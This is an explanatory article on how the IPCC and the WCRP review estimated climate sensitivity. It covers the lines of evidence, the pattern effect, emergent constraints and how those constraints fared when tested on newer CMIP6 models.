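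The IPCC widened the uncertainty about as much as the WCRP review did. With a forcing of 4.0 W/m², the IPCC's sensitivity limits of 1.5 and 5.0 degrees correspond to λ values of −2.67 and −0.80. A bell curve with those values as its 5th and 95th percentiles has a standard deviation of 0.57, close to the 0.6 that the WCRP reviewers chose. But the WCRP curve is centred on −1.01, so its 95th percentile is too close to zero to set a practical upper limit on sensitivity. The IPCC's constraints do set one, mainly because they come from studies that point to lower sensitivities.

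### Where the upper limit of 5 degrees comes from

The IPCC then combined its four lines of evidence:

| Line of evidence | Central value (degrees) | Likely | Very likely | Extremely likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process evidence | 3.4 | 2.5–5.1 | 2.1–7.7 | |
| Instrumental record | 2.5–3.5 | above 2.2 | above 1.8 | above 1.6 |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4 | below 4.5 | above 1.5 | below 8 |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 | | 1.5–5.0 | |
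| Combined | 3 | 2.5–4.0 | 2.0–5.0 | |

An "extremely likely" upper limit and the top of a "very likely" range both mark the 95th percentile, so they can be compared directly. That percentile is 7.7 degrees for process evidence, 8 for past climates and 5.0 for emergent constraints. The instrumental record gives no upper limit, because the warming so far is compatible with a high sensitivity if the pattern effect is strong.

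Emergent constraints are the newest line of evidence, and the IPCC called the method immature. They are also the only single line of evidence with an upper limit as low as 5 degrees, which is the combined upper limit as well. They therefore seem to have decided the top of the range.

Forster and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that statistically combining the other three lines of evidence also gives a 95th percentile close to 5 degrees. They cite the WCRP review, whose main calculation contains no emergent constraints.

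Whether the 95th percentile is close to 5 degrees depends on the prior. Sherwood and colleagues found 4.7 in their main calculation and 5.7 with the uniform prior. The IPCC reports ECS to the nearest half degree, which would round these figures to 4.5 and 5.5. Its 5.0 lies between them, so "close to 5" is a fair description of the WCRP results, though a reader who prefers the uniform prior would want a higher limit.

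The reply is weaker for the IPCC's own ranges, which the chapter did not formally combine. The process evidence puts λ at −1.16 ± 0.40. For past climates, a bell curve in λ that matches a central sensitivity of 3.35 degrees and a 95th percentile of 8 degrees has a standard deviation of about 0.42. Combining the two, with the forcing fixed at 3.93 W/m², gives a λ of −1.17 ± 0.29 and a 95th percentile for sensitivity of 5.7 degrees. The instrumental record would not lower that figure, because it sets no upper limit. Adding the emergent constraints as a fully independent line of evidence would lower it to about 4.6 degrees.

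This is only a sketch, but it suggests that emergent constraints contributed more to the IPCC's upper limit than the reply implies. The WCRP review reached an upper limit of 4.7 degrees without them, largely because it drew stronger conclusions from past climates. The review treats the cooling of the last ice age as strong evidence against sensitivities above 4.5 degrees, whereas the IPCC concluded from the palaeoclimate evidence only that sensitivity was likely below 4.5 degrees, with medium confidence.

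The very likely upper limit also affects the likely range. The IPCC set each end of the likely range about halfway between the best estimate of 3 degrees and the corresponding very likely limit. The likely upper limit of 4.0 is halfway between 3 and 5. If the very likely upper limit had been 5.5, the likely upper limit would have been 4.25 before rounding.

The chapter also states that the assessment is not sensitive to any single line of evidence, and gives this as a reason for adding no further allowance for unknown errors. This is convincing for the lower limit, since process evidence and the instrumental record both support about 2 degrees, but less convincing for the upper limit. The IPCC's confidence ratings reflect the difference, with high confidence in the best estimate, the likely range and the lower limit, but medium confidence in the upper end of the very likely range.

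### More trust for the transient response

The Sixth Assessment gave emergent constraints more weight when estimating the transient climate response (TCR), which the WCRP reviewers had also thought easier to constrain with recent warming. The pattern effect biases TCR estimates less. If it has reduced the warming since the 1970s, it will probably reduce TCR too, so part of the error cancels.

Three studies of post-1970s warming agree closely. Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen (2019) estimated a TCR of 1.67 degrees, with a 5–95% range of 1.17 to 2.16. Tokarska and colleagues (2020) found 1.60 (0.90 to 2.27), and Nijsse and colleagues (2020) found 1.68 (1.0 to 2.3). Using CMIP6 models instead of CMIP5 made little difference.

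Two older studies show how relying on a single model can make a range too narrow. Gillett and colleagues (2012) scaled one model's response to match observed warming and obtained a TCR of 1.3 to 1.8 degrees. A year later they used an ensemble, and the range widened to 0.9 to 2.3 degrees because it now included differences between models.

From these and similar studies, the IPCC assessed a best estimate of 1.7 degrees and a very likely range of 1.1 to 2.3, with high confidence. That range is about as wide as the ranges in the individual studies. For ECS, the IPCC's range for the group was about 40% wider than the ranges in the two studies of recent warming, and it expressed only medium confidence. How much the IPCC discounted the studies therefore depended on the quantity being estimated, even when the observation was the same.

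| Line of evidence | Central value of TCR (degrees) | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process evidence | 2.0 | 1.6–2.7 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Instrumental record | 1.9 | 1.5–2.3 | 1.3–2.7 |
| Emergent constraints | 1.7 | | 1.1–2.3 |
| Combined | 1.8 | 1.4–2.2 | 1.2–2.4 |

The IPCC gave slightly more weight to the instrumental record and emergent constraints when it combined the lines of evidence on transient climate response (TCR), because process evidence relies on models for the ocean's heat uptake. It was also cautious because the two favoured lines use the same observed warming. The combined range is 1.2 degrees wide, as wide as the range from emergent constraints alone.

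### Constrained projections, and an update with data to 2024

Observed warming also changed the projections that governments use. In Chapter 4 of the same report, the IPCC for the first time projected global temperature by combining model runs with observational constraints from past warming and with the assessed ranges of ECS and TCR. The post-1970s warming therefore affected the projections both directly and through the assessment of TCR. The additional evidence narrowed the range for every emissions scenario.

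*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of constraint with observations up to 2024. The record heat of 2023 and 2024 had raised the question of whether the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC thought. The study used the warming between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024 as its observable, taken from 31 CMIP6 models and, for the real world, from the average of four temperature datasets.

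Boardman and colleagues estimate a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.81 degrees, with a likely range of 1.49 to 2.12 and a very likely range of 1.28 to 2.33. With observations only up to 2019, the same method gives 1.76 degrees (1.21 to 2.30), so five more years of data, including the two warmest years on record, raised the estimate by 0.05 degrees. The estimate to 2019 is 0.08 degrees higher than the 1.68 that Nijsse and colleagues found for the same period. Boardman and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to revised temperature datasets, which show more warming this century than the older ones.

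Most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter of the models around the line. In the model that differs most, natural variability could be 2.7 times as large as the method assumes. Increasing the natural-variability part of the observational error by that factor widens the very likely range only to 1.18–2.42. The method does not correct for the pattern effect. The study is also not an independent check on the IPCC, because it uses the same kind of models and the same observable.

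Boardman and colleagues also constrained future warming and compared their results with the IPCC's. The table shows warming around 2090 relative to 1850–1900, with 5–95% ranges. The last number in each scenario's name is its approximate forcing in 2100, in W/m².

| Emissions scenario | CMIP6 models, unconstrained | IPCC, constrained | Boardman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) | 1.7 (1.1–2.3) |
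| SSP2-4.5 | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) | 2.7 (1.8–3.5) |
| SSP3-7.0 | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) | 3.7 (2.6–4.7) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) | 4.2 (3.0–5.5) |

The IPCC's constraints lowered the top of each range by 0.4 to 0.9 degrees and left the bottom unchanged in three of the four scenarios. The pooled constraints in the WCRP review's side calculation moved every figure by 0.1 degrees. Boardman and colleagues conclude that the recent record years do not justify raising the likely ranges, and that keeping warming below 2 degrees remains possible. Under SSP1-2.6, the lowest of the four scenarios, their range still extends to 2.3 degrees. Their correlations between past and future warming are moderate, from 0.66 to 0.81 depending on the scenario and year, so past warming accounts for 44% to 66% of the variation among the models' projections.

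### Why the models' own sensitivities did not count

A simpler way to use climate models is to treat the spread of their sensitivities as the range for the real climate. This spread was the IPCC's main evidence on climate sensitivity up to the Third Assessment Report in 2001. The Sixth Assessment was the first to leave it out of the assessed ranges.

The main reason was to avoid double counting. Models already contribute to all four lines of evidence. For example, researchers use them to estimate several feedbacks, to convert local temperatures from the distant past into global ones, and to judge how feedbacks change as the pattern of warming shifts. Counting the models' sensitivities as a fifth line would have used much of this information twice. The IPCC suggests that the process evidence builds on and replaces the models' estimates.

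The ensemble is also a poor sample of possible climates. Modelling groups share code, and they may retune or discard a model that behaves oddly before publishing its results. Observed warming can influence those decisions. Despite decades of development, the spread of sensitivities is larger in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and some of the highest values come from models that treat clouds outside the tropics more realistically. Improving one process can move a model's total sensitivity away from the assessed range if other errors had been offsetting the earlier error in that process.

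Emergent constraints use the same ensemble to fit a line between the models' sensitivity and something observable, such as recent warming. When several groups publish models with high sensitivities, the ensemble average rises, but the line need not move if those models also show more recent warming. A wide spread among the models also makes the line easier to fit. Shared code and tuning remain a problem for both averages and fitted lines.

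The IPCC did not rule out any model on its sensitivity alone. Models with sensitivities above 5 degrees generally warm more than the observations since the 1970s, and the few that have simulated past climates also fall outside the observed ranges there. But the IPCC still recommended using the extreme models to fit emergent constraints and to provide physically consistent examples of unlikely but severe warming for studies of climate risk.

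## What do the other lines of evidence offer that emergent constraints lack?

Process evidence, the historical record and past climates are each used to estimate climate sensitivity through the energy budget, where every step is a physical quantity that scientists have measured or estimated. An emergent constraint instead infers sensitivity from an observation, using a relationship fitted across climate models. With the energy budget, a critic can identify a doubtful quantity, calculate how much it affects the estimate, and check whether the same error would affect another line of evidence.

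### Process evidence: adding up the feedbacks

Sherwood and colleagues estimated each feedback separately and added the results:

| Feedback | Contribution to λ (W/m² per degree) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Planck | −3.20 | 0.10 |
| Water vapour and the fall of temperature with height | +1.15 | 0.15 |
| Snow and ice | +0.30 | 0.15 |
| Clouds | +0.45 | 0.33 |
| Stratosphere | 0.00 | 0.10 |
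| Chemical make-up of the air | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Sum | −1.30 | 0.44 |

The reviewers treated the errors as independent, so the error of the sum is the square root of the sum of their squares. With a forcing of 4.0 ± 0.3 W/m², the sum gives a median sensitivity of 3.1 degrees and a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6.

Textbook physics gives close estimates of some of these numbers. The radiation law gives about −3.3 for the Planck feedback, and climate models give −3.2. Clouds have no comparable law, so the reviewers divided them into six kinds and assessed each one separately.

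For low clouds over the tropical ocean, the WCRP review relied on satellite records of how the clouds respond when the water below or the air above changes from week to week or year to year. Studies of those records put the local feedback between 0.3 and 1.7 W/m² per degree. These regions cover a quarter of the globe, so the midpoint of 1.0 adds 0.25 to the global feedback. Simulations with grid boxes about 10 metres wide, fine enough to follow the air motions that form the clouds, gave a similar local range. In both the satellite records and the simulations, warming reduces the cloud, probably because more of the surrounding air mixes into it.

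High clouds rise as the surface warms, so their tops stay at nearly the same temperature and send little extra energy to space while everything below them heats up. Theory, satellite observations and detailed simulations support this, and the WCRP review estimates the feedback at +0.20 W/m² per °C of warming.

Because the estimate is a sum, a reader can calculate what a very different answer would require. A sensitivity of 2 degrees implies a λ of −2.0. If the estimates of the other feedbacks are right, clouds would have to contribute −0.25 instead of +0.45, a difference of about two standard deviations.

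A sum of individual feedbacks can leave one out. Sherwood and colleagues checked for this with satellite measurements of the whole planet's energy budget, which include every cloud that responds within a few days. Comparing yearly changes in that budget with yearly changes in temperature gives a λ between −1.13 and −1.25, with an error of 0.5, which is close to the sum of the individual feedbacks. But the check is imprecise. One analysis found −1.18 for 2001 to 2013 and −0.27 for 2001 to 2015, so two more years of data moved the estimate by more than the error of either figure. The reviewers saw a possible missing feedback as a reason to widen their curve and the satellite check as a reason to narrow it, and they left the error at 0.44. This was also a judgement, but it concerned a much smaller part of the answer than the width they chose for the emergent constraints.

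### Historical evidence: one division

The energy budget also gives a sensitivity from the warming that has already happened:

S = ΔF₂ₓ × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

ΔF₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and the other terms are the changes in temperature, forcing and energy imbalance since the late nineteenth century. Subtracting ΔN leaves the part of the forcing that the warming has already offset. With the values that Forster and colleagues use in the IPCC report,

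S = 3.93 × 1.03 / (2.20 − 0.59) = 4.05 / 1.61 = 2.5 degrees.

Most of ΔT comes from thermometer readings, and most of the recent imbalance comes from measurements of ocean heat. The forcing, ΔF, is much harder to estimate. Scientists know the contribution of greenhouse gases fairly well, but aerosols have offset an uncertain share of it by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. The same division would give 3.6 degrees if ΔF were 0.5 W/m² lower and 1.9 degrees if it were 0.5 W/m² higher.

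Sherwood and colleagues used a newer estimate of aerosol forcing, with a 5–95% range from −3.15 to −0.37 W/m², and the formula gave a sensitivity between 1.9 and 14.4 degrees. An older, narrower aerosol estimate gave 1.7 to about 5 degrees. Removing almost all the uncertainty in the warming and the energy imbalance made little difference.

The historical record is much better at excluding low values, and the argument involves hardly any modelling. The planet has already warmed by about one degree, under a forcing that is almost certainly smaller than that of a doubling of CO2, and the ocean is still taking up heat. The reviewers considered these facts nearly impossible to reconcile with a sensitivity below 1.2 degrees and found strong evidence against 1.5 or less.

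### The pattern effect

The division assumes that a degree of past warming set off the same feedbacks as a degree of future warming will. This holds only if past and future warming occur in the same places, which does not seem to be the case.

The tropical Pacific matters most. Air rises over its western side and sinks over its eastern side. When the west warms, the rising air carries the heat upwards and spreads it through the tropics. The warmer upper air radiates more energy to space. It also forms a stronger lid over the cooler surface air in the east, which favours low cloud that reflects sunlight. Both responses restrain warming. When the east warms, the heat stays near the surface, the lid weakens and the low cloud shrinks, which amplifies warming.

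Between 1980 and 2015 the western Pacific warmed markedly, while the eastern Pacific hardly changed and much of the Southern Ocean warmed little. Low cloud increased over the regions of sinking air, even though the planet warmed overall.

Climate models predict that this will change. Upwelling cold water delays warming in the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, but in the long run these regions warm more than their surroundings. Reconstructions of climates since the Pliocene support the prediction. If it is right, clouds have been limiting warming only temporarily, and 2.5 degrees is too low.

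The correction, Δλ, is added to the historical feedback parameter. With the IPCC's inputs, that parameter is −1.61/1.03, or −1.56 W/m² per degree.

| Δλ | Corrected λ | Sensitivity (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.56 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | −1.36 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | −1.06 | 3.7 |
| 1.0 | −0.56 | 7.0 |

One of the two ways Sherwood and colleagues considered for finding Δλ was to use models that simulate both ocean and atmosphere. These gave an average of 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the study. But the models do not reproduce the observed pattern. Their simulated past is too similar to their simulated future, so they probably underestimate the difference between the two.

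The other method feeds the observed sea temperatures and sea ice into models of the atmosphere alone and compares the resulting feedback with the feedback under quadrupled carbon dioxide. The difference averaged 0.6 across six models from four modelling centres, with a range from 0.3 to 1.0. The reviewers preferred this method and settled on 0.5, with a 5–95% range from 0 to 1.0.

The correction moved the peak of the review's historical likelihood from 2.5 to 3.8 degrees, and the IPCC report's historical estimate from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees. The upper limit of the IPCC estimate is as high as 13.8 degrees because a large pattern effect and strong aerosol cooling could both be real. Together they would leave λ close to zero, where high and very high sensitivities fit the historical record about equally well.

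The direction of the correction is well supported, since satellites have recorded the cloud changes and the physics behind them is understood. Its size is much less certain because it depends on a long-term warming pattern from models that fail to reproduce the recent one. The recent pattern resembles known natural fluctuations, which suggests that it is temporary. But it could also be a response to human influence that the models don't capture, in which case the true correction might be smaller. The correction would be larger if the models underestimate how strongly the energy budget responds to sea temperatures, as comparisons with satellite data suggest they may.

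The pattern effect also distorts emergent constraints based on recent warming. But in the energy budget it is a separate term with its own error, so researchers can revise it without changing the rest of the calculation.

### Evidence from past climates

The coldest part of the last ice age was stable for long enough that the energy imbalance was close to zero. That removes ΔN from the problem, and what remains is to compare the cooling with the forcing. Sherwood and colleagues put the cooling at 5 ± 1 degrees relative to the pre-industrial climate, and built up the forcing from its parts:

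| Cause | Forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Less carbon dioxide (190 parts per million instead of 284) | −2.3 |
| Less methane and nitrous oxide | −0.9 |
| Ice sheets and lower sea level | −3.2 |
| Changes in vegetation | −1.1 |
| More dust in the air | −1.0 |
| Total | −8.4 ± 2 |

(The parts add up to −8.5 because of rounding.) A forcing of −8.4 produced 5 degrees of cooling, so a forcing of 4.0 would produce about 2.4 degrees of warming.

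The reviewers then corrected the simple ratio, which is probably too low because most studies suggest that feedbacks restrain temperature changes more strongly in a glacial climate than in today's. They also allowed for the difference between the full long-term response and S. With both corrections, the likelihood peaks at 2.5 degrees and falls to about a third of its peak at 6 degrees.

A sensitivity of 6 degrees would require the ice age to have been about 7 degrees colder than the pre-industrial climate, and the ice sheets and other non-greenhouse influences to have been less than half as strong as researchers have estimated. Still, a likelihood of one third is far too high to rule out 6 degrees, so the ice age evidence limits high values mainly in combination with the other evidence.

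More than 60% of the estimated forcing comes from ice sheets, vegetation and dust, which nobody could observe at the time. Researchers also infer the temperatures from proxies, natural records such as the chemistry of fossil shells, and then need some form of modelling to estimate a global average from scattered sites. The review does not explicitly account for a pattern effect in past climates, because reliable maps of ancient warming do not exist.

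Evidence from the warm mid-Pliocene is limited instead by uncertainty about how much ice there was. The reviewers estimated that carbon dioxide stood at 375 ± 25 parts per million and that other greenhouse gases added about 40% to its effect, for a forcing of 2.2 W/m². The planet was about 3 degrees warmer than before industrialization. Scaling that warming to a doubling of carbon dioxide gives 5.5 degrees, but this figure includes the slow shrinking of ice sheets and the spread of vegetation, which S leaves out. Removing their effect requires an estimate of ice volume from sea level, which was at least 6 metres higher than today but whose upper limit is unclear.

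The two periods are more useful together than alone because researchers mostly use different proxies for each. An error in one set of temperature estimates won't necessarily appear in the other.

### Leaving out one line at a time

If a conclusion rests on several independent supports, it should survive the loss of any one of them. Sherwood and colleagues tested this by repeating their calculation without each line in turn:

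| Evidence used | 5–95% range for S (degrees) |
|---|---|
| All three lines | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without process evidence | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without historical evidence | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without palaeoclimate evidence | 2.2–6.4 |

Any two of the lines of evidence are enough to keep the lower limit on climate sensitivity at 2.0 degrees or above, so one line could be badly wrong without making a sensitivity of 1.5 degrees plausible again.

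The WCRP review's upper limit of 4.7 degrees is less secure, because it rises by 1.7 degrees without the evidence from past climates. In the rough combination of the IPCC's evidence given earlier, the emergent constraints lowered the upper limit by about 1.1 degrees, from 5.7 to 4.6. The WCRP review therefore relies on palaeoclimate for its upper limit at least as heavily as the IPCC relies on emergent constraints. The palaeoclimate evidence may deserve that reliance more, but a reader who distrusts its dust and ice-sheet estimates has good reason to distrust the 4.7 degrees too.

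Leaving out the historical evidence lowers the upper limit slightly. Once the reviewers had corrected for the pattern effect, that evidence favoured fairly high sensitivities and did almost nothing to exclude very high ones.

### Do these lines depend on climate models too?

The reviewers acknowledge using climate models in some way for every line of evidence. If emergent constraints are suspect because they depend on models, the other lines might be suspect too.

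*Statistical constraints on climate sensitivity* (Ribes, 2022) classifies historical and palaeoclimate estimates as purely observational and process-based estimates as purely model-based. It puts emergent constraints in a separate group, for which the model ensemble is the "training sample". The distinction is useful, but the first two labels oversimplify.

Historical estimates depend partly on models. Sherwood and colleagues point out that models help to fill gaps in the temperature record and to estimate the effect of aerosols, and that they are the only source for the energy imbalance before about 1950. Models play a supporting role in these uses, but the step from 2.5 to 3.8 degrees, which accounts for the pattern effect, comes almost entirely from them. At that step the historical evidence is about as exposed to model error as an emergent constraint is.

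Process estimates draw partly on observations. The values for the two cloud feedbacks with the largest uncertainties, from tropical low clouds and anvil clouds, come mainly from satellites. These two account for about 60% of the variance in the cloud total. Three others, from the height of high clouds, clouds over land and low clouds at middle latitudes, take their central values from climate models and add up to +0.40. If the models exaggerated all three by a factor of two, λ would be −1.50 instead of −1.30, and the sensitivity would be 2.7 degrees instead of 3.1. The lower sensitivity is still well within the stated range.

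The objection is partly right, but the other lines of evidence use models differently. An emergent constraint takes the relationship between the observation and the sensitivity from the model ensemble, so it can't produce an estimate without one. The other lines take that relationship from the conservation of energy. Models supply some of the inputs, each with a stated error, and researchers can check many of them against satellites, detailed simulations or theory. The other lines also start from a physical explanation. The reviewers could explain why high clouds should rise before they asked how much the clouds rise in models, whereas the explanations for many emergent constraints remain unverified.

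### When errors are shared

Multiplying the three lines of evidence together also requires that their errors be independent. Sherwood and colleagues give the example that learning the true aerosol forcing of the past century should not change how anyone interprets the ice age or the cloud measurements. This is plausible for aerosols, because an exact value would greatly change the historical estimate but leave the other two unchanged.

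An input that several lines share can affect them by different amounts. If the forcing from carbon dioxide were 10% stronger than the assessments assume, the process estimate would rise from 3.1 to 3.4 degrees. The historical estimate would stay at 2.5, because the stronger forcing would raise the top and bottom of the fraction by almost the same proportion.

The long-term pattern of ocean warming is a bigger problem because two estimates depend on it. The satellite-based estimate of the low-cloud feedback uses the pattern to predict the conditions in which future clouds will form, and the correction for the pattern effect also relies on it. If warming in the eastern Pacific never catches up with warming elsewhere, both estimates are too high, and their agreement would be misleading in the same way as agreement between two emergent constraints from one ensemble.

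The reviewers tested how much an error shared by the process and historical lines would matter. It widened the 5–95% range from 2.2–6.9 to 2.1–7.4 degrees. (The starting range is a little wider than the one without palaeoclimate in the table above, so the comparison that counts is between the two figures in the test.) The loss is modest, but it depends on how strong the shared error is. A simple case shows how. Let two lines of evidence each put λ at −1.2 with an error of 0.45, and let the forcing be 4.0 W/m²:

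| Correlation between the two errors | 5–95% range for S (degrees) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3–5.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.2–7.2 |
| 1 | 2.1–8.7 |

Assuming complete dependence between the lines of evidence lowers the bottom of the range by only 0.2 degrees but raises the top by almost 3. Doubts about independence therefore mostly affect the upper limit, where the review also relies on a single line of evidence.

Other errors would make the lines of evidence disagree, which would alert researchers that something is wrong. If low clouds respond more strongly to the lid of warm air above them than the assessments assume, the pattern effect would be larger and the historical estimate too low. But the lid should also strengthen somewhat as the planet warms, so the process estimate would omit some of the cloud that restrains warming and would be too high. Similarly, if feedbacks amplify warming more in a warm climate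 than the reviewers allowed for, the ice age would give an estimate of today's sensitivity that is too low, and the Pliocene one that is too high.

Emergent constraints from one ensemble rarely expose an error that every model shares, such as the missing cooling from anvil clouds, because the error can bias several constraints in the same direction. The process estimate could also be wrong about anvil clouds, but the historical and ice-age estimates could help expose that mistake.

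## Did later tests support the caution?

The WCRP reviewers set their seventeen constraints aside in 2020, before anyone had tested most of them on the CMIP6 models. The first broad test came out that December and mostly supported the reviewers' decision. Nearly all the constraints based on clouds, humidity and circulation became weaker in the new models. The constraint based on warming since the 1970s gave about the same estimate as before, which supports the IPCC's decision to keep it.

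### How easily chance produces a strong correlation

Earlier work had given reason to expect failures. Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) automated the search for emergent constraints in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*. They divided 48 climate variables from 28 CMIP5 models into 41,741 candidate observables, one for each combination of latitude band, height, season and statistic, and correlated each with the models' ECS. Even if none of the candidates had any connection with sensitivity, about six would reach a correlation of 0.7 by chance across 24 independent models.

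Chance could account for all 41,741 candidates. More candidates passed 0.7 than in 95% of the trials that used random numbers in place of the sensitivities, but those trials treated all 28 models as independent, and some are closely related. When the team replaced the models with statistically independent combinations of them, the excess disappeared, however many independent models they assumed.

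Some of the candidates may still be real. A correlation of 0.7 means that one feature of today's climate accounts for about half the variation in sensitivity, which the team considered unlikely in such a complex system. A weaker but real relationship would be hard to find among thousands of accidental ones. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence unless someone proposed a physical explanation beforehand or has since checked the relationship in other models.

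Researchers who never run an automated search face a milder version of this problem. Caldwell and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that five attempts at the usual 5% significance level carry a 23% risk of at least one false success. Scientists across a whole field make far more than five attempts and tend to publish the ones that work.

The same study tested five constraints from older ensembles on CMIP5, and only one clearly passed. Two used the humidity of particular zones of the tropical atmosphere, and their strong CMIP3 correlations almost vanished. The correlation for the energy balance of the southern hemisphere also almost vanished. The fourth failure is less clear-cut. The size of the seasonal temperature cycle had a correlation with ECS of 0.40 in CMIP1, −0.36 in CMIP3 and 0.35 in CMIP5. A relationship that changes sign is unreliable, but only 12 CMIP3 models had the necessary data,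 and a weak real relationship could change sign by chance in so small a sample.

Small samples also make results depend on which models a study includes. When Caldwell and colleagues added models they had first excluded for technical reasons, one low-cloud constraint's correlation went from −0.63 to −0.29 and another's rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The correlations for the other seventeen constraints hardly changed.

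### Eleven constraints meet new models

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, refitted eleven published constraints to CMIP5 and then to CMIP6. Most of the eleven were among the WCRP review's seventeen, and none had been built with CMIP6 data. Steven Sherwood, first author of the WCRP review, also co-wrote this paper, which tests his own three constraints on air mixing.

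| Observable | Variation in ECS explained, CMIP5 | CMIP6 | Estimate of ECS (degrees), CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectivity of tropical low cloud as the sea warms | 38% | 12% | 3.72 | 4.32 |
| Seasonal response of low cloud to sea temperature | 5% | 62% | 3.35 | 3.79 |
| Tropical cloud compared with southern mid-latitude cloud | 38% | 18% | 3.74 | 4.21 |
| Air mixing, resolved by the model grid | 28% | 3% | 3.65 | 3.77 |
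| Air mixing, smaller scales | 13% | 12% | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Air mixing, sum of the two | 41% | 16% | 3.42 | 3.67 |
| Error in the humidity profile | 8% | 5% | 3.30 | 3.77 |
| Humidity contrast across the tropical Pacific | 24% | 6% | 3.88 | 4.15 |
| Rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | below 1% | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Southern edge of the Hadley cell | 18% | below 1% | 2.97 | 3.75 |
| Year-to-year temperature variability | 31% | 1% | 3.03 | 3.71 |

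Ten of the eleven relationships weakened, and the one for the humidity profile also changed sign. Among those ten, the average share of variation explained fell from 27% to about 7%. Explaining 27% of the variation narrows the models' spread by only 15%, and explaining 7% narrows it by 4%. The 66% ranges for ECS became 51% wider on average.

The estimates rose by 12% on average, from 3.5 to 3.9 degrees, mainly because the models' sensitivities rose. The CMIP5 models in the study have an average ECS of 3.3 degrees, and the CMIP6 models 3.8. Only two of the 28 CMIP5 models have an ECS above 4.5 degrees, compared with 14 of the 42 CMIP6 models. The observables did not change correspondingly, so the fitted lines moved upwards.

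When a fitted line is nearly flat, the real-world observation hardly affects the estimate. The method then returns roughly the models' average sensitivity, with an error about as wide as their spread. The CMIP6 estimates from the Hadley cell, Pacific rainfall and temperature variability all lie within 0.1 degrees of that average. These three constraints now add almost nothing to the models' own sensitivities, which the IPCC had declined to count as evidence. This is a better reason for leaving the constraints out than the WCRP reviewers had at the time.

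Schlund and colleagues still found some skill. Five of the eleven relationships pass a 5% significance test in CMIP6, down from eight in CMIP5, whereas only about one in twenty would pass by chance. But the test assumes that the models are independent, and Caldwell and colleagues cite an estimate that between a quarter and a half of the CMIP5 models were redundant. If CMIP6 is similar, only three relationships pass if a quarter of the models are redundant, and only one passes if half are.

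That last surviving constraint, from Zhai and colleagues, is the seasonal response of low cloud. It explains 62% of the variation in CMIP6, by far the best result in the table, but its results have varied widely between sets of models. It explained 38% among the CMIP5 models that the original paper used, and adding eleven more CMIP5 models cut this to 5%. In CMIP6, the six models whose low cloud shrinks most as the sea warms all have sensitivities above 4.7 degrees. Three of those six are versions of one model, CESM2, so the CMIP6 result depends heavily on a few related models.

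Chance may explain some of the failures, and changes in the models probably explain others. In CMIP3 and CMIP5, models disagreed about sensitivity mostly because they disagreed about low cloud over the subtropical ocean. Some of the high sensitivities in CMIP6 come instead from clouds over the Southern Ocean, and a subtropical constraint provides little information about those. The invented seventh model in the worked example weakened the correlation in the same way.

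A constraint can therefore fail for total sensitivity and still hold for the process it describes. For example, according to Caldwell and colleagues, the combined air-mixing index predicted the low-cloud feedback but not ECS in an ensemble that varied the settings of one model. Schlund and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat such constraints as evidence about the feedback they target, which is the rule the IPCC adopted.

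### The constraint with the best theory

The constraint from Cox and colleagues (2018) started from a physical theory and failed anyway. The theory treats the planet's surface as one box with heat capacity C. Random weather pushes its temperature up and down with a forcing of typical size σ, and the feedbacks pull it back. Writing |λ| for the size of the feedback parameter, σ_T for the size of the variations and α for the correlation between one year's temperature and the next:

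σ_T = σ / √(2|λ|C)

−ln α = |λ| / C

Dividing σ_T by the square root of −ln α removes the heat capacity and leaves a quantity called Ψ:

Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α) = σ / (√2 |λ|)

Since ECS is ΔF₂ₓ/|λ|, it follows that

ECS = √2 × (ΔF₂ₓ/σ) × Ψ

Anyone can calculate Ψ from a temperature record. Across 16 CMIP5 models, its correlation with ECS was 0.77, and the observed value of Ψ gave the estimate of 2.8 degrees.

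Three groups of critics replied within the year. Some objected that Cox and colleagues had isolated the random variations by subtracting a straight-line trend within a moving 55-year window, which leaves in the effects of volcanic eruptions and other outside forcing. Cleaner methods weakened the correlation slightly. Cox and colleagues accepted the point but argued that outside forcing helps, because a more sensitive model responds more strongly to the same eruption. That may well be true, but Ψ then measures something other than the random variability in the theory.

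Critics also doubted that a one-box model could represent a planet with a deep ocean. The team answered that the relationship is still nearly linear in a two-box model, but Annan and colleagues (2020) found that it no longer holds when a deep ocean is added. The estimate ranged from 2.5 to 3.5 degrees depending on the method, and the IPCC did not use the estimate.

The correlation between Ψ and ECS almost disappeared in CMIP6. In *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024), the three researchers who proposed the constraint, joined by Femke Nijsse, checked each assumption behind the formula and found that one no longer held. Ψ can predict ECS only if the random forcing σ is similar in all models, or at least unrelated to their sensitivity. The correlation between σ and ECS was −0.09 in CMIP5 but −0.58 in CMIP6.

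Two CMIP6 models illustrate the problem. GISS-E2-1-G has a sensitivity of 2.7 degrees and CESM2-WACCM has a sensitivity of about 4.8, yet their values of Ψ are 0.17 and 0.18. The random forcing is 0.84 W/m² in the first model and 0.45 in the second. The stronger forcing in GISS-E2-1-G makes up for its weaker response, so the two temperature records look equally variable.

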